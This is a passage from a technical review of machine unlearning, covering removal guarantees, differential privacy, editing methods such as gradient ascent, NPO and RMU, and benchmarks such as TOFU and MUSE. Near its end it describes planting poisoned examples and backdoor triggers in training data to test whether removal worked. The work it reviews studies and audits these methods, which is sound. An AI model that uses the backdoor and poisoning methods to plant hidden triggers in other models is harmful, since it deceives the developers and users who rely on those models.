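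The total noise grows with the number of weights. If each of d weights receives noise of typical size σ, the total change has length σ√d, which is about 141σ for 20,000 weights and 84,000σ for 7 billion. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to a small transformer that classified images with 88% accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

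They also argue that a guarantee of this kind cannot give both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining:

1. The proof covers any starting weights below the size limit, including random ones.
2. If removal starting from the trained model gives good accuracy after a fixed number of steps, then the same steps starting from random weights must give nearly the same accuracy.
3. Starting from random weights is training from scratch, so the removal method would be a faster way to retrain.

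The argument applies to methods that fix the number of steps in advance, regardless of the starting weights. One alternative is to prove a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the original and retrained models are already fairly close. Dolgova and Stich measured this distance in ten pairs of training runs and used it to set the amount of noise. They also added noise to only one block of weights at a time. After removing one of ten image categories, their model reached 83.4% accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining. However, the certificate depends on the measured distance, so if the true distance is larger, the stated ε is too low. Both groups tested only image classifiers, so these methods cannot yet certify removal from the weights of a large language model.

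### Differential privacy as protection in advance

Differential privacy applies the (ε, δ) limit in advance to any two data sets that differ in one record, so a single deletion requires no change to the model. The training program usually caps each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) mentions comparing the models from before and after a deletion as a way to recover the deleted data. With differential privacy, nobody can make that comparison because the developer publishes no second model.

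Guo and colleagues note that most models trained with differential privacy lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large, and this loss occurs whether or not anyone asks for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues also object that the record to be removed still has a small influence on the model. Setting ε and δ to zero would remove that influence, but the model could then learn nothing from its data. Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy does not carry out a removal request, so the developer still has to delete the stored record.

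For a group of k records, δ grows along with ε, to k × e^(kε) × δ. Starting from ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, δ rises to 0.00027 for ten records, which is still useful. For a hundred records it rises to about 22, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Separate requests add up in the same way, because after 100 of them the model should be compared with one trained without any of the 100 records. A text with 1,000 copies on the web also counts as 1,000 records.

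Keeping the same guarantee for k records requires noise that grows at least in proportion to k. Koloskova and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100. Even with a very loose ε of 50, the private model never exceeded 20% accuracy, whereas their method reached 60% with ε = 1.

Removal can use less noise than differential privacy because it has to conceal only the deleted records, with the retain set held fixed, whereas differential privacy must conceal every record in any possible data set. Heinzler and colleagues illustrate the difference with the median of numbers between 0 and 100. If the retain set is 30, 39, 40, 41 and 50, adding any one number moves the median by at most 0.5. In a data set such as 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, adding one number can move it by 50. Differential privacy has to add enough noise for the second case even when the real data look like the first, so it needs 100 times as much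 noise as removal would. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to calculate the smaller amount for real models without heavy computation.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes DP2Unlearning, a method for language models that combines differentially private training with a later removal step to give a formal guarantee. According to the survey, the main limitation is that the added noise makes the model less useful, especially if it was trained on large and varied text.

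## Methods that edit a language model to make it forget

Since no removal proof yet covers the weights of a large language model, developers who want one to forget something use cheaper methods without a guarantee. Most of these methods fine-tune the trained model for a short time to minimise

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model performs worse on the forget set or responds to it differently. The retain loss falls as the model performs better on other text, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

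### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent takes the same steps in the opposite direction, in the hope of reversing the training:

forget loss = average of log p(text) over the forget set

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this method and reported little or no damage to the general ability of larger models.

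Later tests were less encouraging. Many use TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent made the model resemble a retrained one for a few steps at most. Its general ability then collapsed and it produced gibberish.

This happens because gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already forgotten. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability p, gradient ascent lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the token, and 0.99 when the probability has dropped to 1%. The process never stops, because gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit.

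Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, describe two more problems with gradient ascent. If a novel contains the line "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And if the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron", gradient ascent eventually makes it produce "Hermione" instead.

Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent, a combination known as gradient difference, limits the damage. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports tests on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Gradient ascent alone left a utility score of 0.596 after the model forgot 1% of the authors, 0.008 after 5% and zero after 10%. With the retain loss, the scores were 0.581, 0.453 and 0.435. The protection is unreliable, though. When the same researchers made a larger model forget the Harry Potter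 books, gradient difference left it with a score of 0.004 on the knowledge it should have kept, compared with 0.687 for a retrained model.

Gradient ascent is meant to remove data by undoing the training on particular examples. But reversing the training steps does not take the model back through its earlier states, and experiments by Yu and colleagues showed that the result depends on when the data appeared in training. Without evidence that the edited model matches one retrained without the data, a developer can claim only to have suppressed the data.

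### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent the collapse. They started from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and kept only the rejected ones. If p is the current probability of an answer in the forget set and p₀ its probability under the original model, then

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

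The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each answer:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1 and r = p/p₀, this simplifies to 2r/(1 + r). At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO's update is as strong as gradient ascent's. Once the probability has dropped tenfold, r is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. After a hundredfold drop, the weight is about 0.02. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.89 after a tenfold drop, and as β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

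Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

The same damping can leave an answer only partly forgotten. Because p is the probability of the whole answer, small drops in each token's probability multiply. A 20-token answer becomes about ten times less likely when each token's probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.88. With β = 1, the push has by then lost more than four-fifths of its strength, but the model may still give the answer.

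In the 2024 experiments on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that could make the model forget 10% of the authors, keep it useful and pass a test of how closely it resembled the retrained model. The test compares the two models' preferences between right and wrong answers and gives a p-value, called forget quality. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The model typically replaced forgotten facts with fluent but false statements.

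Newer comparisons are less favourable. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NPO, applied to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, had a forget quality of 0.81 for forgetting 1% of the authors, 0.24 for 5% and 0.00 for 10%. NPO can therefore plausibly be said to remove data when the forget set is small, at least on this one test. Otherwise, it can only be said to suppress the data. SimNPO, a simplified version that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length, also scored 0.00 for 10%.

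BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, uses a forget loss that trains the model only to become uncertain about each token. The loss drops to exactly zero once the uncertainty reaches a fixed level, which ends the push to forget. BLADE also takes several repair steps on the retain data before each forgetting step, and trains only a small set of added weights, about 0.2% of the total in a 7-billion-weight model. A retain loss can't reliably make up for a forget loss that has no limit. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replaced BLADE's forget loss with gradient ascent but kept the other safeguards, the model's score on the knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.658 to 0.060.

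### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changes what happens inside the model instead of penalising its answers. The developer chooses a layer and a random direction u of length 1, which then stays fixed. If h is the model's activation at that layer and h₀ the original model's,

forget loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖²

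retain loss = average of ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the constant c sets how far the activations move. After training, all text on the forgotten topic produces roughly the same meaningless activation, so the later layers receive little information about the text. Other text should produce the same activations as before.

The right c depends on the layer because activations are longer in some layers than in others. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), sets the target's length in proportion to the length of the original activation for each text.

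RMU can easily damage related knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features carry the unwanted knowledge, even though harmless topics share many of those features.

Developers use RMU mainly to remove a whole topic, such as how to make biological weapons, and its effect extends to questions outside the forget set. This resembles knowledge removal, but a model that had never read about the topic would treat it as unfamiliar text and would not map it all to one random direction. RMU is designed to suppress knowledge inside the network, so any claim that the knowledge is gone needs separate evidence.

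### Teaching other answers

Eldan and Russinovich wanted a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked what a model that had never read the books would predict as the next word, and trained the model to predict that. They found the replacement words as follows:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to mention Hogwarts and wizards.
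2. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry".
3. They put the substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's score for each possible next token.
4. They lowered the scores of tokens that the further-trained copy favoured more strongly:

   new score = original score − 5 × (increase in the copy's score, if any)

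5. They trained the original model on the unaltered text, with the token that now had the highest score as the right answer.

For example, suppose that after "his best friends," the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10, "Hermione" 9 and "Sarah" 6, and the copy gives them 12, 11 and 6. The new scores are 0, −1 and 6, so the model learns to predict "Sarah".

The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining the model. After 120 steps, a score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books dropped from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. Scores on standard tests declined slightly, for instance from 0.440 to 0.414 on a set of hard science questions.

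The model retained some knowledge of the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts, and it could supply the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that these leaks come from material outside their forget set, such as information about the merchandise and the theme park.

When replacement training fails, the model typically gives confident false answers. The edited model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that when asked who wrote the series, the model replied that no such series existed. The method also depends on distinctive names, and Eldan and Russinovich doubt that it would work as well for textbooks, whose content is ideas.

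A simpler version trains the model to answer "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way often gave the same reply to common-sense questions.

The stated aim of the Harry Potter method is data removal, because it tries to imitate a model trained without the books. The paper notes that the method may also erase what the model learned from encyclopedia articles about the books, which would go beyond that aim. The experiment did not compare the edited model with a retrained one, so it supports only a claim of suppression. "I don't know" training teaches the model how to respond to questions, so it too can support no more than a claim of suppression.

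### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task and its weights before. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding such a vector can give a model an ability and subtracting it can take one away:

new weights = old weights − λ × (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

To make a model less toxic, for example, a developer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in the copy, it becomes 0.44 in the edited model when the scaling factor λ is 1. The subtraction itself requires no training or retain data.

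The method assumes that abilities add and subtract like numbers, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a network's response to weight changes is highly nonlinear. A large λ therefore damages the model's other abilities too. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this on image classifiers, using task vectors transferred from other models. With λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 percentage points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two general tests. With λ = 1, it fell by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the general tests. Above 1, accuracy on all three fell at about the same rate, so the extra subtraction no longer affected the unwanted task more than the others.

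The method is exact in one special case, when a developer wants to undo an entire fine-tuning stage and no training followed it. Subtracting the full change then restores the weights from before that stage, which is the same as going back to a saved copy. Usually, though, the fine-tuned copy shows how the model would learn more of the unwanted behaviour, not how it originally learned it, so the developer can claim to have suppressed the behaviour, but not to have removed the data.

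### Choosing which tokens and layers to change

Most words in a forget set have nothing to do with what the model should forget. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) find the relevant tokens by hiding all the nouns in a question and measuring how much the probability of each answer token changes. They combine this change with the model's uncertainty about the token to get a score, then apply the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens.

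One test used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then measured how much of the correct answers could be extracted from the model. For the authors it was supposed to remember, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with all the tokens, but only to 0.63 with the selected ones. Selection also improved forgetting, lowering the score for the forgotten authors from 0.16 to 0.07. It helped NPO and RMU too, although the models still lost a good deal of what they should have kept. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) has the program learn the importance of each token instead.

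Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to layers. They compared a model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors with one fine-tuned without those in the forget set. The second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those authors, since many of the tokens are ordinary words. When the researchers copied a single activation from a late enough layer of the first model into the same layer of the second, accuracy rose to 100%. The copied activation must already have contained the answer, and the remaining layers only turned it into a word, which even a model that had never seen the author could do.

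The layer at which this became possible varied widely between inputs, but RMU uses the same layer for all of them. TULIP estimates the layer separately for each token in the forget set, then trains the model to remove the part of the activation that points towards that token. When the 8-billion-weight Llama model forgot 10% of the authors, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the best of the other methods and 0.04 for RMU. On a 3-billion-weight model, TULIP scored only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a method that steers activations towards refusals. Kim and colleagues' results are some of the better evidence that a quick edit can remove data, but they come from facts that the model had learned in a brief fine-tuning stage.

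*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also reports that choosing which layers to update improves gradient ascent and NPO, on models with up to about 1 billion weights. PISCES, described in the survey by Xu and colleagues, makes an even narrower edit. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into more interpretable features. It then finds the features that represent a concept and edits the matching directions in the weights. In its tests, PISCES damaged related concepts less than other methods did, but it can remove only features that the autoencoder has found. PISCES aims to remove knowledge of a concept, while token and layer selection do not change the underlying method's aim.

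### Leaving the weights alone

Other methods act only when the model is used. The simplest are instructing the model not to discuss a topic and filtering its output. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that instructions alone lowered a model's accuracy on dangerous questions, though generally less than RMU did. In-context unlearning puts the examples to be forgotten in the prompt with wrong labels, alongside other examples with correct labels. It doesn't require access to the weights, but it works only while these examples stay in the prompt.

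Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, present a more elaborate system called ARIA. The developer

1. trains a sparse autoencoder on general text;
2. records which of its features become active, how often and how strongly, while the model answers questions from the forget and retain sets;
3. trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from these records;
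4. picks a threshold that keeps false alarms on the retain set rare.

ARIA computes the classifier's score at every token the model generates. If the score reaches the threshold, ARIA replaces the answer with "I don't know". Otherwise the original model continues unchanged, so false alarms cause all the damage to other abilities and missed detections cause all the leaks.

On a small DeepSeek model, ARIA lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from 32.8% to zero, and accuracy on a general exam only from 36.0% to 35.5%. Gradient ascent lowered the two scores to 27.2% and 29.5%. ARIA added almost no delay. The models edited by gradient ascent and RMU took longer to respond on forgotten topics because such models often produce repetitive text.

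A score of zero does not mean that the model knows nothing. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, and ARIA scores lower because it declines to answer. Like any filter, it can only suppress what the model knows. On TOFU, ARIA's forget quality was 0.0001, so it clearly behaved differently from a retrained model. The four weight-editing methods in the same test also failed, scoring between 0.014 and 0.037.

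Some of its false alarms came from a feature that responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

### Forgetting and general ability

Methods that make a model forget more usually also reduce its general ability more. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that NPO lowered an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on the forget set by 22.9 percentage points and its score on the retain set by 15.8. Gradient difference lowered the forget score by only 6.3 points and the retain score by 1.5.

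The table gives the results of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, on the 1-billion-weight Llama model.

| Method | General ability (utility) | Probability of forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.591 | 0.116 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 |
| RMU | 0.572 | 0.106 |
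| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 |

The best method in this table depends on the aim. BLADE suits suppression because it keeps general ability intact and almost eliminates the forgotten answers. It suppresses them too much for data removal, since the retrained model can guess some of their words and still gives them a probability of 0.116. RMU comes closest to the retrained model on the two measures together. But Kim and colleagues measured a forget quality of only 0.03 for RMU on the same model and task, so models with similar averages can still behave differently.

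The choice of retain data largely determines which abilities survive. The retain loss penalizes a change to the weights only if it makes the model worse at the retain texts, so it does not directly protect knowledge that those texts do not use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers on dangerous biology and cybersecurity as the forget set and general Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Such articles help to preserve grammar and common facts, but they contain little of the harmless laboratory biology closest to the forgotten material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compared ten methods and found the largest losses on the retain questions closest in meaning to the forget set. Even the method that did best on these questions lost 2.7% to 9.4% on them, compared with 1% to 3% on retain questions overall.

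Adding closely related texts to the retain set protects that knowledge, but it can also protect what the model is supposed to forget. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used BBC news articles for both the retain set and the forget set, all the methods had trouble separating the two. For data removal, the definition of the retain set determines which texts to protect, though a developer may be able to use only a sample of them. For the other two aims, the developer has to choose which texts to protect.

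The weight λ on the retain loss also matters, and raising it does not always reduce forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2 in NPO, the model kept more of its general ability and resembled the retrained model more closely. They suggest that the retain loss preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO changed the facts in it. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 made the model resemble the retrained model less.

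These choices can easily change published rankings. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that NPO can score higher on general ability than the original model, because NPO trains on TOFU's retain set and the general-ability test includes questions from that set. Xu and colleagues point to a comparison in *OpenUnlearning* (2025) in which SimNPO beat RMU on a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility, yet SimNPO hardly forgot anything in the table above. *Forget What Comes Next* therefore runs each method at many settings and compares the whole curve of forgetting against general ability.

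## Measuring whether the influence is gone

A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the right one. Suppose that before an edit, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.30. If the edit raises the wrong answer to 0.45 and leaves the right one at 0.40, a test that checks only the top answer counts this as forgetting. A refusal is no better evidence of forgetting, because it only suppresses the answer.

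A model that has forgotten the data should score the same as one that never saw it, and that score can be well above zero. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model about invented authors before it had read anything about them. On average, its answers contained 36% of the words of the correct answers in the right order, probably because the correct answers repeat much of the question. After the model was trained on text about the authors, the figure was 98%. The right score also depends on the forget set. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image classifier retrained without the forget set should fail if that set is a whole category, but should get most of the images right if they were chosen at random.

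### TOFU and its p-value

TOFU builds the comparison with a retrained model into its score. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another copy without the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten. The second copy serves as the retrained model, though it repeats only the fine-tuning stage. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute

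truth ratio = (average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so answers of different lengths are comparable. The right answer is a paraphrase, since the model may have memorized the original wording. It might be "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", with one of the five wrong answers replacing the genre with "Romance". If the typical probability is 0.8 for the right answer and averages 0.4 for the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model that gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities scores about 1.

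A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the edited model with those of the retrained one. For each possible truth ratio, it takes the share of questions on which each model falls below that value, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value, called forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When Maini and colleagues tried to make the Llama model forget two authors, none of their four methods scored above 0.01. When they tried to make it forget more authors, the models that scored well were unusable.

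A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) correctly describes it as a failure to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. *Replay What Matters* (2026) goes too far in writing that it "supports the null hypothesis". The distinction matters because a small test can miss a large difference. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

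p ≈ 2 exp(−n D²)

where n is the number of questions. With two forgotten authors and 40 questions, D has to exceed about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, 0.10 is enough.

Scores for forget sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.81 for a gap of 0.15 with 40 questions, but only about 0.27 for a smaller gap of 0.10 with 200 questions. In this case, the model with the lower score would be closer to its retrained counterpart. To show that two models are similar, a researcher would have to set a tolerable gap in advance and show that the true gap is probably smaller.

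The truth ratio also measures only one aspect of behaviour. Maini and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, two quite different language models, on the same authors and compared their truth ratios on questions about those authors. The p-value was 0.90, so the test found no significant difference between the models. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes considerably if the test uses the original answers instead of the paraphrases.

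### MUSE and RWKU

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real texts, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with models of 7 billion weights. They set six criteria. An owner of the data would want the model

1. not to reproduce the text;
2. not to answer questions about its content;
3. not to reveal that the text was in the training data.

The company running the model would want it

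4. to keep its other knowledge;
5. to cope with large forget sets;
6. to cope with repeated requests.

The third criterion uses membership inference. Let AUC be the probability that a random article from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random article it never saw. Then

privacy leakage = (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to chance. The original model's was close to zero, because articles it had trained on nearly always looked more familiar than unseen text. Its leakage was therefore about −100%. Leakage can also be positive, if the edit makes the articles look less familiar than unseen text, and an observer can then still pick them out.

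The table gives some of the results for news. The first, second and last columns show overlap with the true text or answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Reproduces forgotten text | Answers about forgotten text | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
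| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

Gradient difference came close to the retrained model on questions about the forgotten articles, but its leakage implies that a forgotten article was less predictable to the model than an unseen one about 98% of the time. Gradient ascent leaked little but made the model unusable. Subtracting a task vector achieved almost nothing. In further tests of gradient ascent and NPO, the models lost more of their other knowledge as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and as more removal requests were applied in sequence.

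Yoon and colleagues object that MUSE compares privacy leakage with the retrained model but treats lower scores on the first two criteria as better. Gradient ascent therefore ranks above the retrained model by scoring zero on both, although a model that never saw the articles scores 20.8 and 33.1.

*RWKU* (2024) tests whether models can forget 200 famous people whom they learned about in pretraining, which is closer to a real request than forgetting invented authors. It has 13,131 questions about these people, more than half of them adversarial questions designed to draw out that knowledge, and 11,379 about related knowledge that the model should keep. It has no retrained model for comparison, and nobody knows which pages such a model would have to leave out or how it would score. RWKU can therefore show how well a method suppresses knowledge, but not whether the method removed the influence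 of particular data.

### Multiple-choice and written answers

Some benchmarks rely on multiple-choice questions, which require the model only to rank the options. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and tested the resulting models on the WMDP benchmark's questions about dangerous biology. They then had the models write their own answers and measured whether these implied the correct option.

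They concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success. NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice score but very different scores for written answers. In one example, models edited with each method picked a wrong option, which counts as forgetting, but wrote nonsense when asked to write an answer. Multiple-choice tests of general ability also failed to detect damage. NPO and RMU did similarly well on them, but NPO was much worse at tasks that require writing, such as following instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

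A test can also make a method look less effective than it is. Methods that teach refusal looked weak on multiple-choice questions, where the test counts the model's highest-ranked option as its answer even if the model would have declined to answer. Some did much better when the model wrote its own answers.

### Membership inference and the worst-protected examples

If removal worked perfectly, nobody could tell an example the model had forgotten from one it had never seen. Membership inference tests this directly, but the result depends on how good the test is. The usual version applies one rule to every example, such as "if the loss is below 0.5, the model trained on it". An easy photograph has a low loss even in models that never saw it, and an unusual one may have a high loss even in models that did, so a single rule can misjudge both.

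In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built a separate rule for each example. For a given photograph, they collected the confidence of many models that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and of many models that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group and checked which curve better matched the confidence of the model under test.

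The experiment used 256 small image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 photographs. Each removal method was used to remove 40 different sets of 200 photographs from each classifier, giving 10,240 edited models per method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before removal, both kinds of test were right over 85% of the time. After removal by the two best methods, the strongest single-rule test was right less than 60% of the time, but the per-example test was still right more than 70% of the time.

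Averages also hide how unevenly a method protects people. An average accuracy of 60% could mean that the test is right 60% of the time for everyone, or that it is no better than chance for 80% of people and always right about the other 20%. Hayes and colleagues found large differences of this kind, and every method made some of the forgotten photographs easier to identify than before. One method also increased the exposure of nearly 70% of the retained photographs, possibly because it trained on them again.

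The causes are hard to fix. A model forgets different examples at different speeds, but an unlearning method usually stops when the average looks right. The researchers tried to stop unlearning each example once the model had forgotten it enough, but the model's confidence in many of these examples kept falling as it unlearned the others.

They also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 made-up ones: random strings, private details and false answers. Then they tried to remove each group. For the private details and false answers, the per-example test's accuracy never fell below 80% when they tried to remove the data by training further on the rest. The (ε, δ) guarantee described earlier would cap it at 73% for ε = 1 and a negligible δ. A test like this can refute such a guarantee but can't prove one, because a better test may exist.

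The test requires the training procedure, similar data and many extra models, so it suits a developer checking its own method more than it suits an outside critic. It may also miss remaining influence on inputs similar to the forgotten examples. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models recognise slightly altered versions of those examples more often than retrained models do.

### Planted poison as a marker

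Rather than look for faint traces of ordinary data, researchers can plant data with an effect that they know how to measure. Pawelczyk and colleagues

1. altered a small share of the training examples, typically 1.5%;
2. trained a model on all the data and measured the effect of the altered examples;
3. gave a removal method the complete list of altered examples and up to 10% of the original training compute;
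4. measured the effect again and compared the model with one retrained without those examples.

The researchers tested eight methods on an image classifier and most of them on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they fine-tuned on film reviews. Some of the poison made a model misclassify chosen images, or reviews containing a trigger word, and some lowered its accuracy in general. For a third, almost harmless kind, they added faint random noise to each chosen example and recorded it. To look for traces of this noise, they computed how the model's loss on the clean original would change with each pixel and compared the result with the recorded noise. The match scores average zero for a model that was never trained on the noise.

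In one test with 750 images, the average score had a magnitude of 0.346 before removal and 0.234 after, so about two-thirds of the signal remained. Chance alone would typically produce an average of about 0.04. Most of the methods had appeared to work well on a standard membership test.

The methods differed more clearly on the poison that lowered accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, the classifier was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% after retraining. Continuing to train on the clean data raised accuracy to 87.7%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Retraining only the last layers reduced it to 49.9%, and gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten categories. Continued training worked best here, but it usually failed against the other two kinds of poison, and no method removed all three.

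Ordinary data may be easier to remove than poison, which attackers design to have an unusually strong effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues found some support for this in simple models, where poison shifted the weights further than random clean examples did, and in directions that training on clean data barely corrects. This objection applies less to the noise, which hardly affected accuracy. Results also depend on the kind and amount of poison. In *MUBox* (2025), one method preserved a classifier's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000.

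### What an outsider can verify

Most of these tests require the model's weights, the training data or a retrained model, and someone who has asked a company to delete their data usually has none of these. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even inspecting the full weights cannot prove that an example is gone, because training can reach the same weights with or without it.

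The earlier example of fitting a mean shows how this can happen. If a training step uses the numbers 4 and 8, the average gradient is m − 6. The numbers 2 and 10 give the same gradient. A company that trained on 4 and 8 could therefore produce a log listing 2 and 10, and anyone who repeated the step from that log would get the same value of m. In a neural network, a substitute batch usually matches only approximately, but an auditor has to allow for small mismatches because different hardware produces them too.

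This argument implies that a company could claim to have removed an example without changing the model, by pointing to another data set that would have produced the same weights. It also implies that even a complete record of the training steps does not by itself prove that an example was absent. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about its procedure, namely that it ran a specified removal algorithm that outsiders can inspect.

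Such an audit would need records from before the request. A company could keep a list of the training files, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the saved checkpoints, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of these records with a third party so that any later changes could be detected. After a deletion, the auditor could check that the file is missing from the new list and rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match. These checks would not expose a company that had logged substitute data from the start. To rule that out, the auditor would have to observe the original training or control the computers on which it ran.

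People who supply data can also test whether its influence is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a scheme by Sommer and colleagues in which users plant a backdoor in their data before handing it over. After asking the provider to delete the data, the users try the backdoor's trigger on the model. If the trigger still works, the data still influences the model. If it fails, the provider may have retrained the model or found the trigger and blocked it.

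## Whether forgotten material can be recovered

A model that passes the usual forgetting tests may still contain the material, so researchers also try to recover it. Those using a chatbot can only change their questions or continue the conversation, while those with the model's weights can also read the probability of every possible next token, compress the model or train it further.

### Asking differently

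In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods on one Llama model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on all of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Four methods (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) change the weights, and the other two only add material to the prompt. AltPO penalises the right answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

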